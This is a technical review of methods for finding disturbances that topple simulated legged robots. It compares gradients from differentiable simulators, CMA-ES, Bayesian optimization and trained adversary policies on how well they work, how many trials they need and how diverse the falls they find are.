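The controller's derivative, $\partial\pi/\partial s$, is easy to compute for a neural network if the engineer has its weights. It is harder to compute for a model predictive controller, because the derivative has to pass through the optimization the controller solves at each step. A compiled controller from another company provides no derivative.

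The score also has to change gradually. In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024) trained walking controllers with PPO and with simulator gradients, subtracting a constant 200 from the reward whenever the robot fell or lifted its legs above its body. The penalty made the PPO controller more robust but had no effect on the gradient-trained one, because the gradient of a constant is zero. For the same reason, the alive penalty that Shi and colleagues gave their adversary would not help a gradient search, which needs a score such as trunk tilt or base height.

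The simulator is the hardest requirement to meet because of how it models contact with the ground. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that early simulators sometimes modelled contact with springs and dampers. Soft springs let the feet sink into the floor, and stiff ones require very small time steps. Many newer simulators use rigid contact instead, which makes the forces change abruptly when a foot lands.

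### Why falling makes gradients grow

Even without any contact events, slopes can become very large when a robot falls. A robot that has lost its balance tips over its foot like an upside-down pendulum. Suppose that its mass is concentrated 0.9 m above the ground and that no controller is acting. For a small lean $\varphi$, gravity gives

$$\ddot\varphi = \omega^2\varphi, \qquad \varphi(t) = \varphi_0\cosh\omega t + \frac{\dot\varphi_0}{\omega}\sinh\omega t, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{9.81}{0.9}} \approx 3.3 \text{ per second}$$

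Both terms contain a part that grows as $e^{\omega t}$. Sensitivity along this part rises about 27-fold in 1 s and 735-fold in 2 s. At 50 steps a second, each step multiplies the sensitivity by only 1.07, but this compounds over the 100 steps of a 2 s fall.

For the 33 kg robot, one extra newton during a single 0.02 s time step changes its speed by 0.6 mm/s. By the formula above, the lean then changes by 0.16° after 1 s and by 4.3° after 2 s. Early forces therefore dominate the gradient, because their effects have longer to grow. These slopes are correct for tiny changes in force, but for ten extra newtons they predict a 43° change after 2 s, far outside the range in which the small-angle formula holds. The search therefore has to change the forces by small amounts at each iteration.

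A working controller instead makes the effect of a push shrink over time. If the effect decays exponentially at a rate of 2 per second, for instance, only about 2% of it remains after 2 s. The gradient with respect to early forces is then almost zero while the robot recovers easily, and it grows as the pushes begin to overwhelm the controller. This helps a search for falls to some extent, because the gradient is strongest near the boundary between recovering and falling.

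Chaos damages gradients more than steady growth does. An upside-down pendulum amplifies a lean in a predictable direction, so the gradient still points the right way. In a chaotic system, nearby trials diverge unpredictably, and their gradients may even have opposite signs. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, traced this problem to the same product of Jacobians and demonstrated it on the simulated four-legged Ant. When they varied the controller's weights along a random line, the loss changed smoothly over a few simulation steps but became extremely sensitive to the weights over longer runs. Averaging over the randomness in the controller's actions smoothed the loss, but the variance of its gradients still grew exponentially with the length of the run.

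Averaging more trials can reduce this variance, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. If the standard deviation of a slope grows 27-fold, restoring the original precision takes about 27² ≈ 730 times as many trials. Metz and colleagues point out that in such cases a method that uses only the scores, without the derivatives, can give a better estimate of the same gradient.

### Where contact makes the slope zero, huge or wrong

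Suppose the search varies only the size of a push, and any push above 150 N makes the robot's foot catch on a step, raising the peak tilt from 10° to 90°. If the tilt is constant on each side of this jump, its slope is zero everywhere except at 150 N, where it is undefined. A gradient search that starts at 140 N therefore has no slope to follow.

Randomizing the push seems to offer a way out. If the search adds Gaussian noise $w$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 N, the average tilt rises smoothly as the mean push approaches 150 N. At exactly 150 N, its slope is

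$$\frac{80°}{\sqrt{2\pi}\times 10\text{ N}} \approx 3.2°\text{ per newton}$$

There are two ways to estimate this slope from $N$ trials. The first-order estimate averages the simulator's derivatives, while the zeroth-order estimate uses only the scores:

$$\hat g_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x + w_i), \qquad \hat g_0 = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(J(x + w_i) - J(x)\big)\,w_i$$

In this example every derivative in the first sum is zero, so $\hat g_1$ is zero no matter how many trials the search runs. The variance of the derivatives is also zero, so it does not reveal the error. The zeroth-order estimate is right on average because its trials fall on both sides of the jump. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar step function to show that first-order estimates are biased when the score is discontinuous.

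With a steep ramp in place of the leap, the average over infinitely many trials is correct, but a typical batch looks precise and is badly wrong. If the tilt rises from 10° to 90° over 0.1 N, the slope on the ramp is 800° per newton, but only about 0.4% of the random pushes land there. A batch of 100 trials then has a 67% chance of missing the ramp and giving an estimate of zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

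Contact can also produce gradients that are correct but too variable to use. Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another towards a goal and optimized the sequence of 200 forces on the first block. The first-order method did better than the zeroth-order one when a soft spring modelled the contact, but worse when the spring was 100 times as stiff.

The bound on the variance of sampled, zeroth-order estimates grows with the number of forces, so these estimates are noisy for a 400-number sequence, where gradients are otherwise attractive. But the bound doesn't depend on the size of the derivatives, so stiff contact and unstable motion affect zeroth-order estimates much less.

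### Mixing slopes with sampled scores

Suh and colleagues proposed combining the two estimates:

$$\hat g_\alpha = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0$$

The obvious weight is $\alpha = V_0/(V_0 + V_1)$, where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the measured variances of the zeroth-order and first-order estimates, because it favors the estimate that varies less. In the example of the foot catching on a step, however, $V_1$ is zero, so $\alpha$ becomes 1 and the mixture uses only the first-order estimate, which is wrong. Suh and colleagues therefore reduced $\alpha$ whenever the two estimates disagreed by more than a set tolerance. In a simulated tennis task, the first-order method missed many of the balls, while the zeroth-order method and the mixture both learned to return them, the mixture slightly faster.

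Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed that the bias exists. They also found that the tolerance had to range from 0.005 to 100 million depending on the task. Their replacement uses the fact that if a smooth score varies a lot between nearby trials, its slopes must be large or vary a lot too. The mixture uses first-order estimates only if

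$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \ \ge\ 2(1-c)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[J]}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\|\hat g_1\|^2$$

where $\hat v$ is the measured variance of individual slopes, $\varepsilon_v$ allows for sampling error, and $c$ is 0.3. For pushes centred on 150 N in the example, the score is 10° half the time and 90° the other half, so its variance is 1,600. The right side is then 2 × 0.7 × 1,600/100 = 22.4, while $\hat v$ is zero. The test fails, as it should, and the search falls back on the sampled scores. Any value of $c$ from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about equally well in their experiments.

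Onoda and colleagues then tested whether bias matters on more realistic tasks. They trained controllers for a cart balancing a pole, a one-legged hopper and the Ant. Ground contact was 50 times as stiff as in an earlier study for the hopper and 10 times as stiff for the Ant. Suh's mixture did no better than simple weighting by variance, even after tuning. Calculating a separate weight for each time step and each action gave the best results on both legged bodies. They concluded that variance was the main problem on these tasks.

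This conclusion may not carry over to a search for falls. As training succeeds, the controller spends more time in a steady gait and less near missed footholds. A search for falls moves towards missed footholds, where the outcome can change abruptly, so bias may matter more than it did on the hopper and the Ant. Separate weights for each time step still make sense for a force sequence. Gradients for forces applied shortly before the peak tilt pass through few Jacobians and are reliable, while forces applied two seconds earlier may need the sampled estimate.

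### Smoother contact

Another approach is to change the contact model itself. One smoothed model multiplies the contact force by

$$s_\kappa(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa z}}$$

where $z$ is how far the foot has sunk into the ground, and is negative when the foot is above it. If $z$ is in metres and $\kappa$ is 50, a foot 1 cm above the floor already gets 38% of the full force. This tells the gradient about the floor before the foot lands, but it is poor physics. Raising $\kappa$ to 300 reduces the figure to 5%.

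Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, measured the effect of this choice on the Unitree G1. They used simulator gradients to train controllers for running, jumping, fighting and dancing motions, and then tested each controller five times in MuJoCo, a simulator with a different contact model:

| Contact stiffness $\kappa$ in training | Falls in MuJoCo, four motions | Extra foot penetration in the training simulator |
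|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 of 20 | 10.6–13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 of 20 | 8.1–10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 of 20 | 2.9–3.4 mm |

The same soft contact could make a search for falls give wrong results, since a push that topples the robot on a spongy floor may not topple it on a hard one.

Stiffer contact makes the gradients noisier, so Aditya and colleagues average them where they are noisiest. When a foot presses on the ground with more than 400 N, which is more than the robot's weight, the simulator makes ten copies of the robot. It shifts the foot in each copy by about 1 cm and changes the foot's velocity by about 2 cm/s. It then runs all ten for two control steps and continues from their average state, so the gradient combines ten slightly different landings. This reduced the variance of the training gradients, and training needed less than a tenth as many samples as PPO to reach a similar reward. The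 controllers also worked on a real G1, which Aditya and colleagues believe is the first such transfer to a humanoid from a differentiable simulator. The evidence for the hardware result is qualitative, mainly videos.

Averaging also changes the trial, because the robot continues from a state that none of the ten copies was in. This is harmless in training if the finished controller works outside the averaged simulation. But a search for falls would have to repeat each candidate push without averaging before recording a fall.

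In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) simulate the motion with ordinary hard contact but use a second contact model in the backward pass, so the softening doesn't change the simulated trial. In the second model, nearby objects exert small forces on each other before they touch. In one test, a robotic arm had to hit a ball with a racket so that a second hand could catch it. The ball initially missed both hands, so the ordinary gradient contained no information about hitting it, and the gradient-based planner failed. With the softened backward pass, the planner solved the task.

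Similarly, when a walking robot's foot passes 1 cm above the edge of a step, the ordinary gradient contains no information about the edge. A softened backward pass could show that pushing the trunk down or sideways would bring the foot into contact with it. Paulus and colleagues tested manipulation tasks and tossed cubes rather than walking, so the method's usefulness for finding pushes that cause trips is a reasonable guess.

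They also found that some gradient errors come from the simulator's time steps. A stiff contact can begin and end within a few steps of 0.002 s, so the result depends on where those steps fall. Their simulator shortens its steps during impacts. In a test with a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. The method works for contact modelled by springs, but with perfectly elastic collisions, a simple bouncing test gave gradients with the wrong sign no matter how short the steps were.

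### Shorter trials and simpler physics

Song and colleagues avoided differentiating through contact altogether. Their robot moves in an accurate simulator, IsaacGym, which provides no gradients. Alongside it they run a much simpler model that treats the body as a single rigid block pushed by forces from the legs. At every step they replace the simple model's state with the accurate one, but keep the simple model's derivatives:

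$$\hat s_{t+1} = s^{\text{accurate}}_{t+1} + \alpha\,\big(s^{\text{simple}}_{t+1} - \mathrm{stop}(s^{\text{simple}}_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a decay factor for the gradient, unrelated to the mixing weight above. The function "stop" returns its input but has zero derivative. The bracket is therefore zero during the trial but contributes the simple model's derivative in the backward pass. Without this state correction, the robot did not learn to walk.

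They also cut each trial into segments of 24 control steps, or 0.24 s, and computed the gradient within each segment. With this method, a single simulated robot learned to walk after 1,000 training rounds, or 24,000 steps, while PPO failed with the same data. With 1,024 robots, the two methods reached nearly the same reward in the same time. The gradient-trained controller also worked on a real quadruped, the Mini Cheetah.

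Both shortcuts need changes before they suit a search for falls. In 0.24 s, the sensitivity of the upside-down pendulum grows only 2.2-fold, which keeps the gradients small. But a push often takes a second or more to topple a robot, so the segment containing the push ends long before the fall. One remedy is a critic like the one in PPO, which estimates the eventual score from the state at the end of a segment. Aditya and colleagues use such a critic, with segments of 32 control steps. A search would have to train the critic on falls, which takes more computation.

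The decay factor causes a similar problem. Song and colleagues set it to 0.9, so at 100 control steps a second, a slope shrinks by a factor of nearly 40,000 over one second. This far outweighs the 27-fold growth from falling, so forces early in the trial would have almost no influence on the search. A factor closer to 1 would preserve their influence.

The single-block model can represent a robot tipping over because its feet push in the wrong place, but not a swinging foot catching on a step or on the other leg. Song and colleagues ran into the same limit in training and had to specify the foot positions with a separate rule, because following the gradient could not produce them. A search built on this model would probably find losses of balance more easily than trips.

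### Gradient searches for failures

The best direct evidence on failure search comes from driving. *KING* (2022) uses gradients to adjust the behaviour of surrounding traffic until a self-driving car crashes. It succeeded significantly more often than black-box optimization and was more efficient. Its gradients pass directly through a kinematic model, which describes how vehicles move without simulating the forces on them. The method gave promising results on different driving agents without adaptation, and training on the scenarios it found made the agents better at avoiding collisions.

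The success of *KING* is weak evidence that a tester without access to a legged robot's controller could use a similar direct path and drop the controller's term from $A_t$. For cars, this is a mild simplification. If another car goes 0.1 m/s faster, it is 0.2 m further along after 2 s, whatever the self-driving car does. But a legged robot without its controller acts like a falling pendulum, so the simplified slopes would grow 735-fold in the same time. They would also leave out the recovery steps that a search has to defeat.

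Dawson and Fan's RADIUM (2024) is a more general tool for predicting robot failures that combines gradients with random sampling. A standard way to combine them, called Langevin sampling, adds noise to each uphill step:

$$d_{\text{new}} = d + \eta\,\nabla J(d) + \sqrt{2\eta\tau}\;\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is random Gaussian noise and $\tau$ sets its strength. The noise lets the search move away from a push that tips the robot to 25° but that small changes can't improve. It doesn't correct a wrong gradient, however, so a foot that catches suddenly is still a problem.

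The legged-robot studies by Song and colleagues and by Aditya and colleagues train controllers rather than search for falls. Aditya and colleagues show that useful gradients can pass through a humanoid's foot contacts during motions such as running and jumping, but neither group tests whether following gradients finds falls faster than CMA-ES or a trained adversary. A search can tolerate poor gradients better than training can, because it can rerun every candidate push in an accurate simulator and apply the fall test there. A wrong gradient then wastes trials but doesn't add false falls to the results.

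An engineer can also check the gradients cheaply before relying on them. Paulus and colleagues compared theirs with differences between nearby trials, and the same comparison works for a force sequence. For a random direction $v$ and a small step $\epsilon$, the two sides of

$$\nabla J(d)^{\top} v \ \approx\ \frac{J(d + \epsilon v) - J(d - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}$$

should agree, and each check takes only two extra trials. The step should match the changes that the search will actually make, perhaps a few newtons per force. If the two sides agree for a millinewton but not for a newton, the derivative is correct but of little use to the search.

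## How many simulated trials each method needs

Published studies measure search effort in units that can't be converted into one another. Shi and colleagues count training iterations, Otomo and colleagues report search time in minutes, and Uesato and colleagues count trials. Even studies that use the same unit differ in their robots, disturbance limits and fall tests.

Training iterations are the hardest to interpret, because each one is a batch of simulator steps whose size the designer chooses. Shi and colleagues' adversary converged after 240 iterations against the simple ANYmal controller, but they don't give the number of robots or the steps per iteration. If each iteration ran 4,096 robots for 24 steps, the batch size Yang and colleagues use, the total would be 23.6 million steps, or about 118,000 trials of 4 s. With 1,024 robots, it would be about 29,000 trials. The true figure could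 lie well outside this range.

Simulator steps are a safer unit for comparing methods than minutes, which depend on the computer and the simulator, or trials, which vary in length. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, a robot gets up to 20 s to cross each terrain, as much simulation as five trials of 4 s. Some simulators can also save a state mid-trial and restart from it, so a search that changes only the last second of a 4 s force sequence needs only a quarter of the steps. Corso and colleagues count this reuse among the strengths of path-planning searches, which grow a tree of partial trials towards a failure.

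The limit on disturbances can change the number of trials needed as much as the search method does. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, pushed a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot, as it tried to walk at 0.4 m/s. Each run alternated 1 s of force with 1 s of rest for up to 10 s and used one of two controllers, picked at random. The robot fell in 17% of 1,000 runs with random forces from one set and in 10% with forces from another, so random testing would find a first fall after about 6 trials on average with the first set and 10 with the second. On ANYmal, 1,000 standard push tests found no falls. A search that needs 50 trials to find a fall would therefore be slower than random testing on Cassie but much faster than the standard tests on ANYmal.

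### Why no search is fastest on every controller

Weng and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem for safety testing. Let $A$ and $B$ be two searches that choose from the same set of disturbances and never repeat a trial. For any list of outcomes $g$ from $m$ trials,

$$\sum_{f} P(g \mid f, m, A) = \sum_{f} P(g \mid f, m, B)$$

where the sum runs over every possible system $f$. Averaged over all of these systems, every search is as likely as random testing to have found a fall after $m$ trials. The reason is that for every system in which a push from the left causes a fall, there is another in which the same push is harmless.

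The average includes unrealistic systems, such as a robot that falls at 100 N, stays up at 101 N and falls again at 102 N. On a real robot, similar pushes usually have similar effects, and every search method relies on this. Weng and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their tests, because engineers designed those robots for a particular job.

The Cassie results support the weaker conclusion that the number of trials needed depends on both the search and the controller. One controller was most vulnerable to pushes from behind and to the left. A search that began with those pushes would have found falls quickly for that controller but slowly for the other, which had different weak directions. Starting with the hardest pushes is not reliable either, since at one walking speed a controller stayed up under a sideways force of 20 N but fell under 10 N.

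The theorem covers only searches that use the same set of disturbances. A search over single pushes and an adversary policy use different sets, and Weng and colleagues argue against comparing them by number of trials because they may never reach the same end point. For example, if only a double push can topple the robot, a search over single pushes will run forever without finding a fall.

### Three costs worth counting

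The most obvious measure of a search method's efficiency is the number of trials it needs to find the first fall. This number varies between runs, and some runs find no fall. Suppose ten runs have a budget of 10,000 trials each, six find a fall after about 500 trials, and four find nothing. The successful runs average about 500 trials, but the ten runs together used about 43,000, or about 7,200 per successful run. A study that reports only the successful runs therefore understates the number of trials needed per success by a factor of about 14.

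Finding the smallest disturbance that causes a fall takes additional trials. An engineer can repeat the search with different disturbance limits, halving the range each time. Six searches narrow a range of 0 to 100 N to less than 2 N. A search that finds no fall uses every trial it is allowed, so if each search is allowed 10,000 trials and three of the six find no fall, the total is at least 30,000 trials.

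Halving is safer when searching for a disturbance limit than for the size of a single push. The Cassie controller that fell at 10 N and stayed up at 20 N would mislead a search that halved the push size. But a 20 N limit also allows the 10 N push, so raising the limit never removes a fall from the disturbances the search can try, although the search may fail to find it.

Shi and colleagues trained one adversary to attack at any strength by varying the limit at random during training and giving it to the adversary as an input. They then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up, which takes only a few trials per step. For the competition controller, they instead scaled down a finished attack. The robot fell with orientation errors of up to 3° but not 2°, both in simulation and on hardware. Scaling takes even fewer trials, but an adversary trained specifically for 2° might have made the robot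 fall.

The third use of trials is testing each new version of the controller. A team that updates its controller every week runs the first search once but tests a new version about fifty times a year, so this testing can take more trials than the other two uses.

### Reported budgets

The table converts reported costs into trials where the study gives enough detail.

| Method | Study | Task | Reported cost | Trials |
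|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Shi and colleagues | Push a simulated ANYmal until it falls | 240 iterations | Not reported |
| Differential evolution | Otomo and colleagues | Find harmful torque errors on Ant | 1,250 minutes | 12,000 per generation |
| Archive search using CMA-ES | *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains* | Find many difficult terrains for Cassie | 1,000 iterations, about 8 hours | 4 million |
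| Cross-entropy method | O'Kelly and colleagues | Estimate the crash risk of the faster driving system | 100 rounds of 5,000, then 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Bayesian optimization | Ghosh and colleagues | Find failures in three simple simulated systems | 200 to 250 trials per run | 200 to 250 |
| Failure predictor | Uesato and colleagues | Find a pose from which a humanoid falls | Median of 33 trials | 33, plus 200,000 from the controller's training |
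| Simulator gradients | Song and colleagues | Train a quadruped to walk | 24,000 steps of 0.01 s, or 240 s of walking | Equivalent to 60 trials of 4 s |

The figures in the last column range from 33 to 4 million, but much of that range comes from differences between the tasks. The terrain search produced a collection of terrains, the failure predictor stopped after one fall, and Song and colleagues trained a walking controller. The first row is the closest to a search for pushes on a legged robot, but its search effort can't be converted to a number of trials.

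### One processor or thousands of parallel robots

A calculation for the simulated humanoid shows how much run time depends on the hardware. It compares Bayesian optimization on the push described by four numbers, CMA-ES on the smooth curve described by 20, and a trained adversary policy. Because the budgets are assumed and the searches cover different disturbances, the calculation compares only their run times, not their chances of finding a fall.

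Let $N$ be the number of trials and $R$ the number of rounds, meaning the number of times the search has to wait for results before choosing what to try next. A trial takes time $c$ on one processor, a batch takes time $b$ on a parallel simulator, and the algorithm itself computes for time $h$ between rounds. The elapsed times are then roughly

$$T_{\text{one}} = Nc + Rh, \qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = R\,(b + h)$$

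With one processor, the elapsed time depends mainly on the number of trials. A parallel simulator can finish a round of thousands of trials in seconds, so the elapsed time depends on the number of rounds instead.

The terrain search gives a realistic speed for the parallel simulator. It ran 4,000 trials of up to 20 s in about 30 s on two consumer graphics cards, so it simulated up to 2,700 seconds of walking per second. At that speed, 4,096 trials of 4 s take about 6 s. The other assumptions are:

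- One processor runs a 4 s trial in 1 s.
- Bayesian optimization runs 200 trials, one at a time, and spends 3 s fitting its model and choosing each one.
- CMA-ES needs 5,000 trials with its default batch of 12, which is five times as many as it takes to renew 63% of the covariance. On the parallel simulator it uses 20 batches of 4,096 instead.
- The adversary trains for 240 iterations of 98,000 steps. Each iteration covers 0.48 s of walking by 4,096 robots, which takes 0.7 s to simulate in parallel, and updating the networks takes another 0.5 s.

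| Search | Trials on one processor | Time on one processor | Trials in parallel | Time in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 200 | 13 minutes | 200 | 13 minutes |
| CMA-ES | 5,000 | 83 minutes | 82,000 | 2 minutes |
| Adversary training | 118,000 | 33 hours | 118,000 | 5 minutes |

On one processor, the search with the fewest trials is also the fastest. On the parallel simulator, Bayesian optimization still uses the fewest trials but takes the longest, because it runs 200 rounds and leaves almost all the simulated robots idle. CMA-ES uses 16 times as many trials as before but finishes about 40 times sooner.

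Bayesian optimization is slow here because it waits for each trial's result before choosing the next, but it can also choose trials in batches. Doumont and colleagues choose 20 at a time. At that batch size, 200 trials would take 10 rounds, or about a minute if each round took a few seconds. But the search would choose each trial without the results of the other 19 in its round, so it might need more than 200 trials in total.

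Random testing also becomes much more effective on the parallel simulator. In the 13 minutes that sequential Bayesian optimization takes, the simulator could run about 530,000 trials, enough to test every combination of 27 values each for the push's direction, timing, size and duration. Being able to test such a grid makes a sequential search over these four parameters hard to justify.

A slow simulator reverses this. If a detailed model of soft ground takes 10 minutes per trial and runs on one processor, Bayesian optimization needs about 33 hours, CMA-ES 35 days and adversary training more than two years. Hardware tests have the same problem because they can't run 4,096 trials at once.

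The assumed budgets are the least certain part of the calculation. If the adversary needed ten times as many iterations, its parallel time would rise to 50 minutes, making it the slowest method. CMA-ES would be slower than sequential Bayesian optimization only if it needed more than six times as many batches. A gradient search follows the same formula, but each round takes a few times longer because of the backward pass.

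### Testing the next version of the controller

Training an adversary seems worthwhile because it can then attack a new controller without further training. Running it for 1,000 trials uses less than 1% of the 118,000 trials assumed for training.

Rerunning an old adversary on a new version of the controller can reveal a weakness without the trials needed to train another adversary, but if the robot stays up, the new version may have learned to resist only the old one. Shi and colleagues showed this with a controller that they had deliberately trained without sideways pushes. An adversary made it fall by pushing it to one side. Retraining against that adversary made the controller more robust to such pushes, but a newly trained adversary made it fall by pushing it to the other side. Rerunning only the old adversary would probably have missed the second weakness.

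Let $q$ be the chance that the old adversary still makes the robot fall. If the engineer tries it first and trains a new one only when it fails, the expected cost of finding a fall is

$$1{,}000 + (1 - q) \times 118{,}000$$

trials, assuming that the new adversary succeeds. That is about 60,000 if $q$ is one half. The saving disappears when the new version is actually robust, because the old adversary then fails and the engineer still has to pay for a full search. Reuse makes it cheaper to reject a bad update, but it barely reduces the cost of gaining confidence in a good one.

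Continuing to train the old adversary may take fewer iterations than training a new one, because it has already learned how to time a push. But it starts out strongly biased toward the old attack, and PPO changes a policy only a little at a time, so it may keep pushing to the side that the update has protected. Training two adversaries, one from the old weights and one from random weights, would guard against this but require more simulated trials.

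The other methods can also reuse earlier results. CMA-ES can start from the old centre with a large step size, a gradient search can start from old force sequences, and a surrogate model can use its old predictions as the prior mean. As with the failure predictor, this helps only if the new version fails in similar ways to the old one. Weng and colleagues cite a warning from driving research against reusing concrete test scenarios, because a scenario that is dangerous for one vehicle may not be for another.

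Weng and colleagues found a form of reuse that keeps a statistical guarantee. They first mapped the walking speeds and accelerations from which Cassie stayed safe under one set of forces. To find out whether the map also held for a different set, they checked it with new runs instead of drawing another map. The check needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1 - \varepsilon)}$$

runs without a fall, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated failure rate and $1 - \beta$ is the confidence. This is the formula behind the $3/n$ rule, which uses 95% confidence. Weng and colleagues used 99.99%, which requires about $9.2/\varepsilon$ runs.

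| Tolerated failure rate | Runs to check the old map | Runs to draw a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 | 271 |
| 1% | 917 | 3,061 |
| 0.1% | 9,206 | 18,482 |

Checking took 30% to 50% as many runs. Weng and colleagues changed the forces, not the controllers, but an engineer could check an updated controller against the old version's map in the same way. If the check fails, the engineer also needs a new map. A pass covers only disturbances like those in the check, so it doesn't rule out a fall that a trained adversary could find.

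### What tests on cars and other systems suggest

Corso and colleagues base their comparison of the methods mainly on work with cars and aircraft. In their view, reinforcement learning needs many trials and is harder to train, but it is better suited to long trials because a policy doesn't have to store the whole sequence of disturbances. Methods that optimize the sequence directly need less from the simulator, but their search space grows exponentially with the length of the trial.

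Policy gradient methods can't learn from trials run by older versions of the policy, so they constantly need new ones. Newer methods store past steps and train on them repeatedly. An adversary trained this way might need far fewer than 118,000 trials, which would help most when the simulator is slow.

In direct comparisons on other systems, different methods came out best. Eriksson and colleagues' trust-region search beat CMA-ES on object-pushing and path-planning tasks, while Ghosh and colleagues found that a search using a badly fitting surrogate model could do worse than random testing. In traffic simulations, *KING* beat black-box optimization by following gradients. Weng and colleagues describe a driving study that claimed its method was better than an earlier one because it needed fewer runs to crash a car running the Apollo self-driving software. They object that this shows an advantage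 only on Apollo.

Some of these results probably carry over to walking better than others. The gap between two cars usually changes gradually with how hard one of them brakes, whereas a missed foothold makes the score jump. These jumps are likely to shrink the advantages of surrogate models and gradients, and to affect CMA-ES less. Differences that come from the number of rounds should carry over almost unchanged, because they don't depend on the physics.

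### A fair test on one legged robot

None of the legged-robot studies in the table of budgets compares two of the four families on the same controller. Otomo and colleagues compared a population method only with random search and a method that uses estimated slopes, and they judged the methods by reward rather than by falls. A fair test would run all four families and random testing in one differentiable simulator.

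The methods should search the same set of disturbances. The force curve with ten points on each axis would work if straight lines joined the points. Bayesian optimization, CMA-ES and the gradient search would choose all 20 numbers before the trial. The adversary would choose the next two numbers, one for each axis, every 0.4 s after seeing how the robot responded, so its forces would form a curve that the other methods could have chosen. The robot should start every trial from the same pose. A separate test with varied starting poses would then show how much the adversary gains from responding to the robot.

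The methods also need the same search score. If $J_k$ measures how close the robot is to falling at step $k$, the adversary's reward could be the increase in the highest value so far:

$$r_t = M_{t+1} - M_t, \qquad M_t = \max_{k \le t} J_k$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the peak score minus the starting score, so the adversary maximizes the same quantity as the other methods. It needs $M_t$ as an input, because the reward for a given tilt depends on the largest tilt so far.

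The budget should count every simulator step, including those in failed runs and those used to train predictors. The results should give the share of runs that have found a fall after 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million trials, and the elapsed time on one processor and on a parallel simulator. Sequential Bayesian optimization would have to stop early, and the results should show after how many trials it stopped. Each method should get the same number of trials for tuning its settings, on a controller that is not part of the test. Otherwise the comparison may mostly reflect which method its designers know best.

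Three controllers would be a reasonable minimum, because the two Cassie controllers failed so differently. All should be neural networks so that the gradient search can be run on them. The disturbance limits should include one at which random testing rarely finds a fall, because every method does well when falls are common. Running each method with 20 random seeds per controller would show, with 95% confidence, that a method that succeeded every time has a true success rate of at least 86%.

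The test should also record which disturbances and starting states led to each fall. In a driving test by Weng and colleagues, a trained adversary caused the highest failure rate, but from one starting position it braked too early and the car stopped safely. A simpler scripted adversary waited longer to brake from the same position and caused a collision.

Testing five methods on three controllers with 20 seeds each requires 300 runs. If each run used a million trials and the simulation ran as fast as in the terrain search, all 300 would take about five days of simulation on two consumer graphics cards. This estimate excludes backward passes, tuning and the single-processor timings.

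## Whether a search finds different falls or the same one again

A search that finds its first fall quickly may keep finding the same fall. Suppose it reports 1,000 pushes that topple the simulated humanoid, all pointing about 80° to the left and landing within 0.1 s of the same point in the stride. Each time, the robot is standing on its left foot, swings its right leg across to catch itself, and trips. One change to the controller might prevent all 1,000 falls, but the engineer still wouldn't know how the robot responds to pushes from the front.

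Near-copies like these are easy to produce because a small change to a push rarely changes the outcome. If one failure mode covers 20° of direction, 0.1 s of timing and 50 N of size, a grid with steps of 1°, 0.01 s and 1 N includes 10,000 pushes from that mode alone. The number of falls is therefore a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. A weakness that the search misses also remains after the others are repaired. After Shi and colleagues retrained the controller against pushes to one side, the robot still fell when a new adversary pushed it to the other.

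### Counting the same six falls in different ways

To count failure modes, an engineer has to decide when two falls are different. The six falls below are invented examples in which a humanoid takes one stride per second and every push has the same size and duration.

| Fall | Push direction | Time of push | What happens | Limit crossed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80° | 1.2 s | Right foot hits left ankle, robot falls left | Tilt |
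| B | 80° | 2.2 s | Right foot hits left ankle, robot falls left | Tilt |
| C | 85° | 2.2 s | Right foot clears, toe catches, robot falls forward | Tilt |
| D | −80° | 1.7 s | Left foot hits right ankle, robot falls right | Tilt |
| E | 180° | 1.5 s | Knees fold, robot sits down | Height |
| F | 180° | 2.5 s | Knees fold, robot sits down | Height |

The simplest measure of whether two falls differ is the distance between the disturbances that caused them. Here, two pushes count as the same if they differ by no more than 15° and 0.2 s. Other measures compare the robot's motion before the fall or which limit the robot crossed.

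| Measure | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Push direction and clock time | A / B, C / D / E / F | 5 |
| Push direction and phase of the stride | A, B, C / D / E, F | 3 |
| Motion | A, B / C / D / E, F | 4 |
| Motion, with mirror images merged | A, B, D / C / E, F | 3 |
| Limit crossed | A, B, C, D / E, F | 2 |

The count ranges from two to five, and two of the measures agree on three while grouping the falls differently.

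The distance between two disturbances is easy to compute, but it is an unreliable guide to whether they cause the same fall. Measured by clock time, A and B are far apart although they are the same fall one stride apart, and B and C are close together although they are different falls. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, make the general point that well-spread behaviours correspond to well-spread parameters only when the mapping between them is linear. The mapping from pushes to falls is far from linear, since a difference of 5° can decide whether a foot clears an ankle.

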